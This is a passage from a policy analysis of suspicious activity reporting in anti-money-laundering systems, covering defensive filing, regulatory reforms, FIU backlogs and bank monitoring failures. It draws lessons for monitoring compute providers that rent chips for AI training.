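These figures fit the model, but they are a weak test of it. They cover only a few years, and much else changed after September 11, 2001, including what federal agents spent their time on. Takáts's count of prosecutions also includes only cases in which laundering was the most serious offense. If a SAR helped convict a drug dealer whose most serious offense was trafficking, the count would omit the case.

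Banks themselves say that they file defensively. The Wolfsberg Group says its members have gradually lowered their threshold for filing. They tend to report whenever a warning sign has produced an alert and they can't fully verify that the transactions were legitimate, which is a much lower standard than the law's. Keller's bank can seldom prove that a cash deposit came from selling sofas, so a bank that reports whatever it can't verify will report many shopkeepers.

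The Wolfsberg Group also sees no reliable evidence that useful information has grown in proportion to the number of reports, and it warns that authorities can receive more reports than they can analyze. Its members have an interest in this conclusion because they would save money if regulators demanded less, but they are also describing their own behavior, and not very flatteringly.

#### What Italian inspections did

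The best test of whether pressure on banks produces useless reports comes from Italy, and it mostly contradicts Takáts. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses detailed records from the Bank of Italy and the country's financial intelligence unit. They cover on-site inspections, any action the authorities took afterwards, and the number and quality of the reports that banks filed before and after. The paper uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period. This removes trends that affect all banks, such as a general rise in reporting.

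Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities then intervened. So banks respond to pressure, as the filing rule implies. But Gara and colleagues found that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports, which should have made up most of it if the inspected banks had merely become frightened.

This result is compatible with the model, in which more pressure improves reporting as long as a bank is monitoring too little. The inspected banks may have been in that position. Inspectors may also have shown banks what to look for, which a fine doesn't do. Either way, the study is a good reason not to assume that every increase in reports after a crackdown is defensive. It also suggests that whether Takáts's warning applies depends on how much pressure banks already face, which probably differs between countries.

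#### The value of a weak report

The model also assumes that the authorities use reports to choose whom to investigate. But an agent who searches FinCEN's database for a firm already under investigation can find Keller's transfer even if her bank hardly suspected her. A million other weak reports don't make it harder to find, because they don't match the search. This agent may reasonably want banks to report more, including cases that would look worthless to someone reading the reports one by one.

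The narrative in a SAR also conveys some of the bank's doubt. An investigator can tell "the customer refused to explain the source of the cash" from "the deposits matched a rule". Takáts's extreme result, in which reports become completely uninformative, holds only if the authorities can't tell such reports apart. With searchable databases and decent narratives, extra reports should do less damage than he predicts. They remain a problem for anyone who has to read the reports without a name to search for, including officials looking for suspects they haven't heard of.

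#### Reports on the same customer

Once a bank has reported a customer, it has more reason to report her again. Its written record of suspecting her would make a later failure to report harder to defend, which raises q. The second report also takes less work to write because the bank can copy much of the first, which lowers c. However, the second report usually gives the authorities less new information. If Keller keeps making deposits just under $10,000, her bank could file several reports that differ little except in their dates.

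An agent may still want some of these repeat reports, because a later one can show that the activity has grown or moved to another account. But a count of SARs gives the fourth report on Keller's shop the same weight as the first report on somebody else, so part of any growth in the total may come from banks reporting the same suspicions again.

### What US regulators have tried

Regulators have long known about the problem. According to Takáts, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank supervisor, deliberately leaked a memo in 2005 to reassure banks that it had no "zero tolerance" policy. Twenty years later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still complained of supervisors' "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation", which FinCEN quotes in its April 2026 proposal.

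The United States and Europe moved from fixed rules toward a "risk-based approach", in which banks concentrate on the customers most likely to launder money. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) attributes this switch to excessive and useless reporting. The new approach gives banks more discretion, but this helps only if they believe supervisors will accept their decisions, because a bank that expects to be second-guessed will file a report anyway.

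#### The guidance of October 2025

In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank supervisors answered four common questions about SARs. FinCEN wanted to stop banks from "needlessly expending resources" on work that doesn't give law enforcement the information it needs. The answers clarified existing duties without creating new ones.

According to Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank doesn't have to file a SAR merely because transactions, like Keller's deposits, are at or near the $10,000 threshold for cash reports. A bank wouldn't have to report a pizzeria just for depositing $9,500 every Monday. Keller's bank would probably still report her because of the three branches and the foreign wire.

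FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) clarified that banks don't have to separately review a customer after filing a SAR to see whether the activity has continued. They can rely on their ordinary monitoring instead. They also don't have to document a decision not to file.

Requiring a bank to write a memo whenever it closes a case without reporting it encourages defensive filing. Suppose the memo costs $60 and a report costs $100. Filing then costs only $40 more than not filing, so with a fine of $100,000, it becomes worthwhile when the chance of being fined for not filing reaches 0.04 percent, instead of 0.1 percent. Removing the memo requirement therefore reduces the incentive to file defensively. However, a bank may keep writing memos voluntarily, because the guidance doesn't change the fine and a memo is useful evidence if a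 supervisor later asks why the bank didn't report a launderer.

#### The proposal of April 2026

FinCEN's proposed rule of April 2026 goes further because it would change when supervisors can punish a bank. FinCEN concedes that a bank can't, in practice, detect and report every potentially illicit transaction. The rule would treat a bank's program as effective if the bank has designed it properly and carries it out "in all material respects", even if the program misses some crime.

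If a bank's program is properly designed, regulators could take enforcement action or serious supervisory action under the program rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, not for isolated or technical failures. Supervisors acting under FinCEN's authority would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' written notice before a serious action and consider its opinion of the bank's program. This should make it harder for one strict examiner to set the standard for every bank.

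The proposal lowers q in the filing rule. In the earlier case, the fine is $10 million, 1 in 100 customers is guilty, and the authorities punish 1 in 50 omissions. If they punished only 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty would fall from $2,000 to $20, and the bank would save money by closing the case. Takáts's safe harbor has much the same purpose.

Banks may not feel that safe, though. The limit wouldn't protect a bank whose program is badly designed, and a bank might fail to update a good program when its business changes. FinCEN also says that some failures could still count as material, such as monitoring systems that miss large volumes of transactions. A compliance officer who closes a case can't know whether a supervisor will later treat it as an isolated mistake or as one of many. Banks would also still have a separate duty to file SARs, and nothing in the proposal penalizes them for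 filing useless ones.

Regulators also still impose large penalties. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations, its largest penalty against a securities broker under these laws. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes recent enforcement as focused on willful misconduct and repeat offenders, and UBS had paid $14.5 million in an earlier case. A $125 million penalty is large enough to justify a report at a very small q, though honest banks might find the focus of enforcement reassuring.

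A smaller change may also help. In September 2026, the agencies confirmed that banks may ask customers about a transaction or the source of their funds, as long as they don't reveal that a SAR exists. Banks could already do this, but some may have avoided asking for fear of breaking the secrecy rules. Keller's bank can ask about the cash before it decides whether to report her. If her answer is convincing, the bank has better information and less need to report her just in case.

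FinCEN's April proposal isn't yet law. On November 30, 2026, WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) still described it as a proposed rule. The other bank supervisors proposed matching rules in April, and the Federal Reserve proposed its own version in July. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports that critics and supporters disagree about whether the proposal would make supervision smarter or merely weaker. Nobody can measure whether banks would file fewer weak reports until regulators apply it.

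### What the model predicts for compute providers

The November 2026 export rule already puts some of this pressure on companies that sell AI chips, because it presumes that a seller who ignores a red flag knew about the forbidden use. This raises q, since officials no longer have to prove what the seller knew. If they could prove it in only one case out of five before the rule, a presumption that always held would multiply q by five.

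Sellers apparently have no SAR to file, so they can't protect themselves with a cheap report and may refuse the sale instead. Refusing loses them the profit on the sale, which replaces c in the filing rule. If the expected penalty is $3,000, a seller should turn away a doubtful customer who would bring in $2,000 of profit and keep one who would bring in $500,000, or at least spend some money investigating further. The model therefore predicts that sellers will refuse mainly small or unfamiliar customers.

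If governments later require compute providers to report suspicious workloads, providers will be more likely to file defensive reports than to refuse customers, since filing a report lets them keep the customer. The physical measurements tested so far would make defensive reporting worse. At the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, only about 0.3 percent of a provider's alerts would be true if 1 workload in 10,000 were forbidden training. If the authorities imposed a $10 million fine for one in ten of the forbidden workloads that a provider failed to report, leaving an alert unreported would carry an expected penalty of about $3,000. Even if a report cost $1,000, the provider would save money by reporting every alert without investigating any.

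Governments might also set very high fines, because a dangerous AI model could do far more harm than one laundered payment. Takáts's advice is hardest to follow in this case. If the authorities respond to greater harm by investigating more, providers already face a greater chance of being caught, and also raising the fine may lead them to file more, less informative reports.

#### Duties that would weaken the incentive

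Defensive reporting depends on doubt about what the provider should have suspected, and a duty tied to a measured quantity removes much of that doubt. A bank has no reason to file a currency transaction report on a $4,000 deposit. Takáts treats currency transaction reports as a separate and easier problem, because the authorities can check afterwards what the bank should have done. Similarly, a data center operator that has to report customers above 12 million TPP, the measure of chip capacity in the November rule, gains nothing by reporting one who uses 5 million.

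Even when the measurement is clear, an unclear rule leaves some doubt. Minato Compute, the hypothetical operator near Osaka, would probably count its two restricted clients together to be safe.

One of Takáts's assumptions could also be easier to relax for compute providers than for banks. A provider can store the power and traffic measurements that its software used, and a regulator can later run the same software on them. If the law specified the software and its alert threshold, a provider that followed the procedure could show that it had no duty to report a workload, even if the workload turned out to be forbidden. The provider could also attach the software's score to each report, so that officials could start with the highest scores.

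Fixed limits are easier to evade, however. Takáts describes the vagueness of "suspicious" as deliberate, because it leaves launderers unsure what will be reported. Banks are unsure too, so they file too many reports. A government that gives compute providers a precise rule can expect fewer defensive reports, but evaders will know exactly how much computing they can use without being reported.

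## What the authorities do with the reports and what results

National financial intelligence units (FIUs) receive far more reports than their staff could read carefully. They cope because investigators mostly use the reports as an archive to search once they have a suspect, and only a minority of cases begin with a report. This suits prosecutors, who can use a report years after the bank filed it. An archive is less useful for stopping a dangerous AI training run, because somebody has to act on the report before the run ends.

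### How many reports arrive

US businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier they had filed 4.3 million SARs and 20.6 million CTRs, so the number of SARs grew by about 12 percent and the number of CTRs by about 4 percent.

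FinCEN had the equivalent of 259 full-time employees that year, according to the U.S. Treasury's budget document *FinCEN FY 2027 BIB*. If they had all spent their time only on SARs, each would have had about 18,500 to read, or 74 every working day. They also write rules, fine banks and answer more than 1,000 requests a year from foreign FIUs.

The British FIU, which is part of the National Crime Agency, received 866,616 SARs between April 2024 and March 2025, mostly from banks. A levy on regulated businesses paid for 80 full-time posts in the unit, according to HM Treasury's *Economic Crime Levy Report 2024-25* (2026). The National Crime Agency explains that the unit sends the most sensitive reports to the agencies that should investigate them and that police forces get access to most of the rest. The agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* show that 1,101 reports, or about 1 in 790, went to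 counter-terrorism police.

### Germany's unread reports

Germany's FIU also tried to pick out the important reports, and then lost track of them.

Germany moved its Financial Intelligence Unit to the customs service in 2017. Reports of suspected laundering soon arrived faster than the unit processed them, and the backlog grew from 877 in June to 25,824 in December, according to the Bundestag's *Krisenbewältigung bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*. The unit eventually cleared that backlog, but the number of new reports kept rising, from 77,252 in 2018 to 144,005 in 2020, according to the country's data protection commissioner, the BfDI.

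From January 2020, the FIU used a keyword-search filter to sort incoming reports by risk, and analysts were to study the reports it selected. Many of these waited months or years for an analyst to start on them. At the end of September 2022, the FIU had not finished work on 100,963 reports that it had classed as relevant. This figure appears in *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, the German federal government's April 2023 answer to questions from opposition members of parliament.

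The finance ministry supervised the FIU but apparently didn't know about the backlog. Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, told a parliamentary committee in September 2021 that there was none. The ministry says it first learned otherwise in August 2022, from a passing remark in a routine progress report on the unit's reorganization. Until then, the FIU had assured it that selected reports went straight to analysts, and the numbers of completed reports had looked normal. Those numbers don't include unfinished work, so a supervisor also needs to know how many reports are waiting and how old they are.

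The ministry told the committee about the backlog in October 2022. The head of Germany's Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU) resigned that December, officially for personal reasons, according to PYMNTS's *Backlog Forces Resignation of Germany's Anti-Money Laundering Head*. In February 2023 the ministry disclosed another 188,860 reports whose final status was unclear, bringing the total to 289,823. The FIU planned to analyze only 58,288 of them in depth, about a fifth, and the government refused to publish the criteria for choosing them.

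The government couldn't say how much money the backlog involved. Banks had to enter the amount of each transaction, but they often filled required fields with unusable information, according to the Bundesregierung's *Unbeantwortete und weitere offene Fragen zu Missständen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, an answer from June 2023. The ministry hadn't intervened in how the unit worked, according to the same answer, because international standards require an FIU to be independent in its analysis. The ministry could check whether the unit obeyed the law but not whether it organized the analysis sensibly.

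The FIU borrowed customs staff to clear the backlog, aiming to finish in May 2023, and sent the ministry daily progress reports. It had changed its procedure in November 2022 so that every selected report would go directly to an analyst. Consultants recommended better filters and computer systems. More staff alone might not have prevented the problem, since the government had already added many posts after 2017.

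According to Vedrenne's *German FIU Rights Ship, Reconciles with Law Enforcement*, the FIU later appeared to have recovered. It received 320,000 reports in 2023, 4 percent fewer than the year before, and its new director attributed the drop to putting quality before quantity. Its systems now also reject reports with missing required fields, according to PayTechLaw's *FIU Annual Report 2025*.

### Reports that start cases and reports that support them

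A SAR such as the one on Ruth Keller, the furniture seller, can start an investigation only if it stands out from millions of others soon after it arrives. It can also turn up in a search by an agent who already has a suspect, and for that it only has to be in the database.

In fiscal year 2025, 11.7 percent of the investigations opened by criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax agency, began with a Bank Secrecy Act report, according to the agency's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). About nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report (SAR), and most of the others with a currency transaction report (CTR). But the database of reports held at least one on the main suspect in 88.6 percent of all the investigations opened that year, and the investigators searched it in 94 percent of their cases.

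By the agency's own count, nearly nine in ten investigations began with something other than a report, although its chief calls the reports "often the first signal that something isn't right" in a press release by the IRS (2026). The 88.6 percent figure overstates how often the reports help, because two thirds of the suspects had a CTR, and anyone who runs a busy restaurant is likely to have one, whether or not a tax investigator learns anything new from it.

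The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and estimated that more than 72 percent of such staff had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. Investigators who used the reports found them relevant most often for identifying new suspects or expanding an existing investigation. Agencies searched the database of reports while working on about 133,000 cases in 2018, almost a third more than in 2014.

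By fiscal year 2025, the authorities were running 63.9 million searches a year, according to FinCEN. About 2.5 million were made by people using FinCEN's own search tool. The rest came from federal agencies that have built the data into their own systems, presumably in large part through automatic matching. About nine in ten users who answered a FinCEN survey said the data helped them find new leads. This is weaker evidence than GAO's survey because the response rate was low, as FinCEN acknowledges, and FinCEN didn't check whether satisfied users were more likely to answer.

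#### Two ways to calculate the rate of use

The same data can make the reports look essential or nearly useless. Across the five FBI programs FinCEN lists, the share of active investigations linked to a SAR or CTR ranged from 15 percent for terrorism to 48 percent for drugs. The other three programs cover complex financial crime, corruption and transnational organized crime.

About 20,000 of the 4.8 million SARs filed that year, or 0.4 percent, were on subjects of these programs. For CTRs the share was below 0.1 percent. These rates are discouraging for a bank that wants to know whether anyone used its reports, but the database helped in a third of the FBI's cases.

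The low rates understate the use of reports in some respects. The FBI is only one of 464 agencies that can use FinCEN's search tool, and a report filed this year may match a suspect in 2030. A single successful case can also draw on many reports. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports in 37 successful prosecutions that agencies nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, an average of 437 per case. Agencies chose these cases as showcases, and they led to 96 convictions and $1.1 billion in seizures, so an ordinary case probably uses far fewer reports.

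An archive also keeps information about people who have done nothing wrong. By May 2020 the "information pool" of Germany's financial intelligence unit held 282,584 reports, including some it had judged to be of no substantial value and others it hadn't processed. Germany's federal data protection commissioner called the database unmanageable. An investigator may want to keep every report because any of them might match a name one day, but that argument would justify keeping any number of reports for any length of time.

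### What higher thresholds would remove

The banking industry has asked for higher reporting thresholds. FinCEN estimated, according to GAO, that if Congress and the regulators had doubled the main thresholds, to $20,000 for CTRs and $10,000 for SARs, banks would have filed 65 percent fewer CTRs and 21 percent fewer SARs in 2018. At the same rates, they would have filed about 14 million fewer CTRs and 1 million fewer SARs in fiscal year 2025. CTRs would fall more, presumably because many cash deposits are only a little over $10,000, while suspicious activity often involves much larger sums.

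Law enforcement agencies told GAO that a higher CTR threshold would give them less financial intelligence and harm their investigations. In 46 percent of the investigations the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025, the main suspect had a CTR below $20,000. The median amounts were around $12,000, so a $20,000 threshold would have removed at least half of the CTRs on these suspects. Many of the suspects would still have had a SAR or a larger CTR in the database.

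With the higher threshold, investigators would lose a lot of background information, but very few investigations would fail to start. Only about 1 percent of IRS investigations began with a CTR. Among investigations based solely on a CTR, 67 percent had a main suspect with a report below $20,000 in which the bank had added several cash transactions together. If the investigations based solely on a CTR are the same ones that began with a CTR, the higher threshold would have put about 7 in every 1,000 IRS investigations at risk.

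With a higher CTR threshold, the authorities might also lose some SARs indirectly. Keller attracted attention because she split her cash into deposits just under $10,000. If the threshold had been $20,000, she could have deposited $15,000 at once without triggering a CTR or creating an odd pattern.

Britain has tried something similar on a small scale. A British bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the FIU for consent before it proceeds with a transaction, which protects the bank from a charge of money laundering. In January 2023 the government raised the minimum for such requests from £250 to £1,000 and added an exemption for banks that want to pay out a customer's money and close the account. The number of requests fell, with no marked effect on the amount of money the authorities kept from suspects, according to the Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2* (2025). This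 result gives some support to higher thresholds, but only a little, because cases worth less than £1,000 could never have contributed much to a total in the hundreds of millions, even if a few of them involved terrorism.

### From alerts to convictions

Few of the alerts from a bank's software lead to action by the authorities. Perhaps 20 to 100 of every 1,000 alerts become reports, at the rates Redhead's interviewees gave. Europol, the European Union's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that authorities investigated only about 10 percent of reports further. At that rate, they would investigate 2 to 10 of the original 1,000 alerts.

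In 2019 Germany's FIU received 114,915 reports and passed 17,565 to prosecutors, and 343 cases ended in a judgment, a charge or a penal order (a conviction without a trial), according to the legal article *Neue Behörden alte Probleme*. That is about 3 such outcomes per 1,000 reports. If the same rate applied to the 20 to 100 reports per 1,000 alerts given above, a bank would produce one such outcome for every 3,000 to 17,000 alerts.

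These rates come from different countries and years, so they give only a rough order of magnitude. They also leave out every report that helped a case someone else had started, so they understate how useful the reports are. They are a fairer measure of how often an alert by itself leads the authorities to a criminal.

US agencies report outcomes more generously. In fiscal year 2025, the FBI arrested 5,957 people with ties to Bank Secrecy Act reports, and 2,795 such people were convicted. Between 2023 and 2025, IRS cases that used the reports had a conviction rate of 98 percent. Neither figure measures how much the reports contributed. A person can have ties to a currency transaction report that nobody needed, and most IRS cases involve a report, so there are few cases without one to compare them with.

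The British government has tried to measure how much SARs contribute. Home Office analysts used a database of asset recovery cases in which investigators can tick a box to show that a SAR helped. In the financial year ending in March 2023, SARs helped the authorities freeze, seize or otherwise deny suspects £230.4 million in assets, 36 percent of the total by value. At the later stage, when a court orders a person to give up money, the share was 18 percent. The analysts linked SARs to at least 73 convictions.

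These are minimum figures, because investigators often forget to tick the box or don't know that a lead came from a SAR. Even so, 73 convictions are very few for a country that receives more than 850,000 SARs a year. If the true number were ten times as high, there would still be more than 1,000 reports per conviction.

England and Wales had 3,756 convictions for money laundering in 2024, whether or not a SAR was involved. Laundering was the most serious offense in only 1,036 of them. A count limited to those cases, like the US count Takáts used to test his model, would miss almost three quarters of the total.

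### The dispute over effectiveness

Ronald Pol made the best-known case against the system in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020). He compared the criminal money that authorities recover with estimates of what criminals make, and concluded that the policy affects less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances.

British authorities recovered £243.3 million in the financial year ending in March 2024. The Home Office gives several estimates of the criminal money involved, so the share recovered depends heavily on the estimate used.

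| Estimate of criminal money per year | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| £12 billion (cash that criminals generate in the UK) | 2.0% |
| £100 billion (money laundered through or within the UK) | 0.24% |
| £300 billion (one reading of "hundreds of billions") | 0.08% |

The Home Office calls the two larger amounts only "a realistic possibility" and says that the scale of laundering is still hard to estimate. Those amounts include foreign money that passes through British companies or banks, much of which British authorities couldn't recover however well they worked. But the recovered share is small by any of these estimates, and Pol is surely right that most criminals keep most of their money.

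The system may also deter crime, so low recovery doesn't show that it has almost no effect. Suppose a drug dealer keeps his cash in a garage because he is afraid to take it to a bank. He can't easily buy a house with it, and another criminal may steal it. Or suppose he pays a professional launderer 15 percent instead of 5. In both cases monitoring has made crime less profitable, but there is no conviction, no seizure and probably no SAR.

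But an ineffective system would leave no case files either, so critics can answer that deterrence is a convenient excuse. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday, who study financial crime and its regulation, argue in *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (2018) that the available data can't show whether the system works. Official evaluations tend to check whether countries have the right laws and institutions, and nobody has a reliable measure of how much laundering there would be without them. GAO made a related complaint about the United States in a 2024 report subtitled *Better Information Needed on Effectiveness of Federal Efforts*.

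I find Levi, Reuter and Halliday more convincing than Pol on the overall effect. The evidence is good enough to conclude that authorities recover little money and that most reports don't lead to a case, but not to estimate how much crime the system prevents. After more than fifty years of reporting, the lack of an estimate is itself a serious failing. A compute monitoring system would have the same problem. If ten years passed without a catastrophe, its supporters and critics would disagree about whether it had deterred one or nobody had been planning one.

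### Who would read reports about computing

So far, the few reports under the November 2026 rule on foreign data centers go to BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Any agency that received reports of suspicious workloads would need the authority to make a provider stop a job and engineers who can interpret power and network measurements.

The number of engineers the agency needs depends mostly on how many reports providers file. Suppose one engineer takes a week to study a report, question the provider and reach a decision, or about 45 reports a year. With 500 reports a year, the agency would need 11 engineers. If frightened providers filed 50,000, it would need about 1,100, more than four times FinCEN's staff. FinCEN can manage with 18,500 SARs per employee because it doesn't have to decide what to do about each one.

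An agency with too many reports would naturally filter them, as the German FIU did. Filtering reduces the work, but staff still have to start on the selected reports in time. A two-year delay may let a money launderer escape, and in AI computing it would mean that the developer had finished the model long ago and could have copied it anywhere.

A training run could end before anyone reads the report about it. Suppose Minato Compute, the hypothetical operator near Osaka, becomes suspicious on day 20 of a 100-day run. Under the usual US deadline for banks, it could wait until day 50 to file a report. If the agency has a two-month queue, an engineer would open the report on day 110, ten days after the run ends. A rule for compute providers could copy the banks' duty to telephone the authorities about urgent violations, but this would help only if providers can tell which cases are urgent.

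#### Asking before the event

The British consent procedure is a better model than an ordinary SAR for stopping something. Banks and other businesses made 57,666 requests for consent in 2024-25, according to the IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). That is about 7 percent of all British SARs. The authorities decided them in 2.8 days on average and denied suspects a record £382.6 million, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The FIU can decide quickly partly because it has a specific question to answer and can leave the other 93 percent of SARs in the archive.

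A compute provider could similarly hold a suspicious job until the agency approved it. If 10,000 chips sat idle for 2.8 days at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, the delay would cost an innocent customer about $1.3 million. The agency's review would probably take longer than 2.8 days, because an engineer may have to find out what a training run is for, while an official reviewing a payment can check the names against police records. The agency could reduce the cost by requiring customers to apply before they book the chips.

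FinCEN also runs a program to stop stolen money before it disappears. When a company discovers that it has paid a fraudster, FinCEN quickly contacts its counterparts in the country that received the money. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to the program, and its partners froze half of it. The program works this well because victims know that a crime has happened and report it, but an AI model that is still in training hasn't yet harmed anyone who could make a report.

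#### What an archive could still do

An archive of compute reports would be somewhat useful for prevention if another source named a suspect in time. If an employee warned the authorities that a start-up was secretly training a model for a restricted company, they could search the archive and find out within minutes which data centers the start-up used. The authorities already ask banks similar questions. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent financial institutions 1,065 requests about 6,883 suspects and got 64,259 positive responses.

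An archive could also reveal customers who split their computing between providers, like the restricted company in the earlier example that rents from three unconnected operators. Providers would have to file reports of quantities, like CTRs, for rentals below the legal limit as well as above it. Software could then add up each customer's chips every day, even if no one had found the customer suspicious.

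After an incident, investigators could use the records to find out who trained the model, which is one of the purposes Heim and colleagues had in mind. The prospect of prosecution may deter a company with executives and assets in a country that would prosecute them. It would do much less to deter a foreign government, or a group that expected to be out of reach by the time anyone searched the records.

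## What monitoring misses

A bank can produce thousands of false alerts and still let hundreds of millions of dollars of criminal money through. The two problems are connected because false alerts take up staff time, and a bank that wants fewer of them may switch off the rules that produce them, as court papers from the United States and Britain describe. Banks also miss launderers who spread their money across several banks or companies, because each bank then sees too little to be suspicious.

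### Payments the software never screened

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money, among other charges. It agreed to pay $3.1 billion to settle with the Justice Department and three regulators, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

According to the Department of Justice's charges in *United States of America v. TD Bank US Holding Company* (2024), the bank's software didn't screen 92 percent of its transactions between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74 percent of the total value. They included most checks, transfers between TD accounts, and all domestic payments over the ACH network, which is used to pay wages and bills.

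The share by value is probably the fairer measure, because the payments TD screened were larger, averaging about $5,000 compared with about $1,250 for those it left out. But if launderers had used every type of payment in proportion to its value, even perfect software would have caught at most 26 percent of their money.

In 2008, TD began limiting what it screened, and it never systematically reviewed that decision. In 2012, it raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments, largely because nobody was monitoring them. Staff then proposed rules to cover these payments, but an executive rejected the proposal.

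The main reason was money. TD expected every department to keep its budget flat from year to year, a policy it called the "flat cost paradigm". From 2014 to late 2022 it added no new monitoring rules and removed at least nine. When executives considered new thresholds for payments to high-risk countries, they approved only changes that would not increase false alerts.

In 2019 a consultant told TD that its outdated settings were producing so many alerts that staff couldn't focus on high-risk customers and transactions. With better settings, TD might have had fewer alerts and caught more crime, but somebody would have had to pay to change them.

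Around 2011, TD had also switched off several rules on large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and switch them back on, but they stayed off for 11 years. Another gap opened when TD introduced Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. TD eventually extended two rules designed for wire transfers to cover Zelle payments. These rules flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days, so hardly anyone could trigger them.

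Three laundering networks moved about $670 million through TD Bank. Da Ying Sze, who ran the largest, had tried many banks and said TD had by far the most permissive policies, so he took most of his money there. He also gave its employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

TD filed currency transaction reports (CTRs) on Sze's cash, but more than 500 of them, covering over $400 million, didn't name him as the person making the deposit. An agent who searched FinCEN's database for his name wouldn't have found those reports. Although the size of a transaction triggers a CTR, the report still depends on a teller to record who made the deposit.

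#### A fault that nobody noticed

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid a A$700 million penalty in 2018 for failures that, unlike TD's, were accidental. The judgment approving the penalty, *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (Yates, 2018), describes an error in merging data from two computer systems. The error left some fields empty, so for almost three years the monitoring software produced too few alerts, or none, on 778,370 accounts. Nobody can know how many transactions it missed. Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case* attributes A$100 million of the penalty to this failure.

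The bank also introduced a new code for cash deposits at its deposit machines and forgot to update the software that reported large ones. It filed 53,506 reports late, about 95 percent of those due from the machines. About 1,650 of the deposits were connected to laundering syndicates that the police were investigating or prosecuting.

The bank learned of the missing cash reports from AUSTRAC, the Australian regulator and financial intelligence unit (FIU), which had noticed anomalies in the bank's reporting. A regulator can use the amount of cash a bank handles to estimate how many cash reports it should file, but has no similar way to estimate how many suspicious customers it should have. If the software stops producing alerts, the result therefore looks much like a month with little suspicious activity.

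#### Data centers outside the rule

Compute monitoring would have larger gaps than bank monitoring because a government can only require reports from providers in its jurisdiction. Any scheme would miss facilities in countries that refuse to cooperate. The November 2026 export rule also doesn't cover restricted companies that rent chips in the United States.

Suppose monitored data centers hold 60 percent of the world's AI chips, and their software detects 95 percent of the forbidden training there. If evaders chose data centers at random, the authorities would learn of 57 percent of forbidden runs. Raising the detection rate to 99 percent would increase this only to 59 percent, while extending monitoring to 80 percent of chips would increase it to 76 percent. The true figures would be lower because evaders don't choose at random. Sze compared banks before he settled on TD, and a company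 planning a forbidden training run has even more reason to compare data centers, since it needs only one that will accept it.

Monitoring can also miss activity inside a monitored data center. New chips may report their power use in a different format, just as Commonwealth Bank's machines used a new code, and software that doesn't recognize the format will produce no alerts. A provider can catch this fairly easily by checking every day that each chip it rents out has sent measurements, and by occasionally running a harmless training job to see whether an alert appears.

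### Warnings that staff closed

In 2021 the British bank NatWest became the first bank convicted under the country's money laundering regulations, over a customer its own staff had repeatedly reported. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021) give an unusually full account of what happened to those reports.

The customer was Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer. NatWest turned it down at first because of the risk, then accepted it in November 2011 with a "high" risk rating. The bank expected sales of £15 million a year and didn't expect to handle any of the company's cash. Over the next five years, Fowler Oldfield deposited about £365 million, of which £264 million was cash. It brought in up to £1.8 million in cash a day.

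NatWest's software mistakenly treated cash delivered to the bank's cash centers as checks, which were subject to weaker rules or none. The bank had at times switched these rules off, for example because they produced too many alerts. In 2013 it also reclassified its customers by industry and moved Fowler Oldfield from "precious metals" to "wholesale of metals and metal ores". The company's risk rating dropped from high to low soon afterwards, probably as a result, though the bank could never establish exactly why.

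Staff noticed anyway that Fowler Oldfield's cash was odd. One cash center reported large numbers of Scottish banknotes, unusual for a business so far from Scotland, and a musty smell that suggested long storage. At another branch, the cash arrived in black bin bags that tore under its weight. Between November 2013 and June 2016, employees made 11 internal reports about the company, and the software produced 10 alerts.

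NatWest filed no suspicious activity reports (SARs) about the company itself until the police told the bank in June 2016 that they were investigating it. The bank then filed 13, some about activity dating back to 2013.

#### Why the investigators closed the cases

Most of the investigators worked in a new office, set up to improve the bank's handling of alerts. They had little experience, many soon left, and managers emphasized closing each alert within 30 days. For much of the period they also couldn't see the bank's records of what Fowler Oldfield was supposed to be doing. So they asked the manager responsible for the account, who met the customer often and, as the bank's lawyer suggested, may well have come to trust it. He said the cash was normal for the business, and they mostly believed him.

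Each investigator also looked at one alert at a time, which loses a lot of information. In the illustrative bank from earlier, only 1.6 percent of alerts are true, but if a customer triggered a second, independent alert, the probability of guilt would rise to 72 percent. Real alerts on the same customer aren't independent, because an innocent business with unusual habits will trigger the same rule every month. But warnings from a cash center, a branch and the software are based on different evidence, so the combination should count for much more than the same warnings considered separately.

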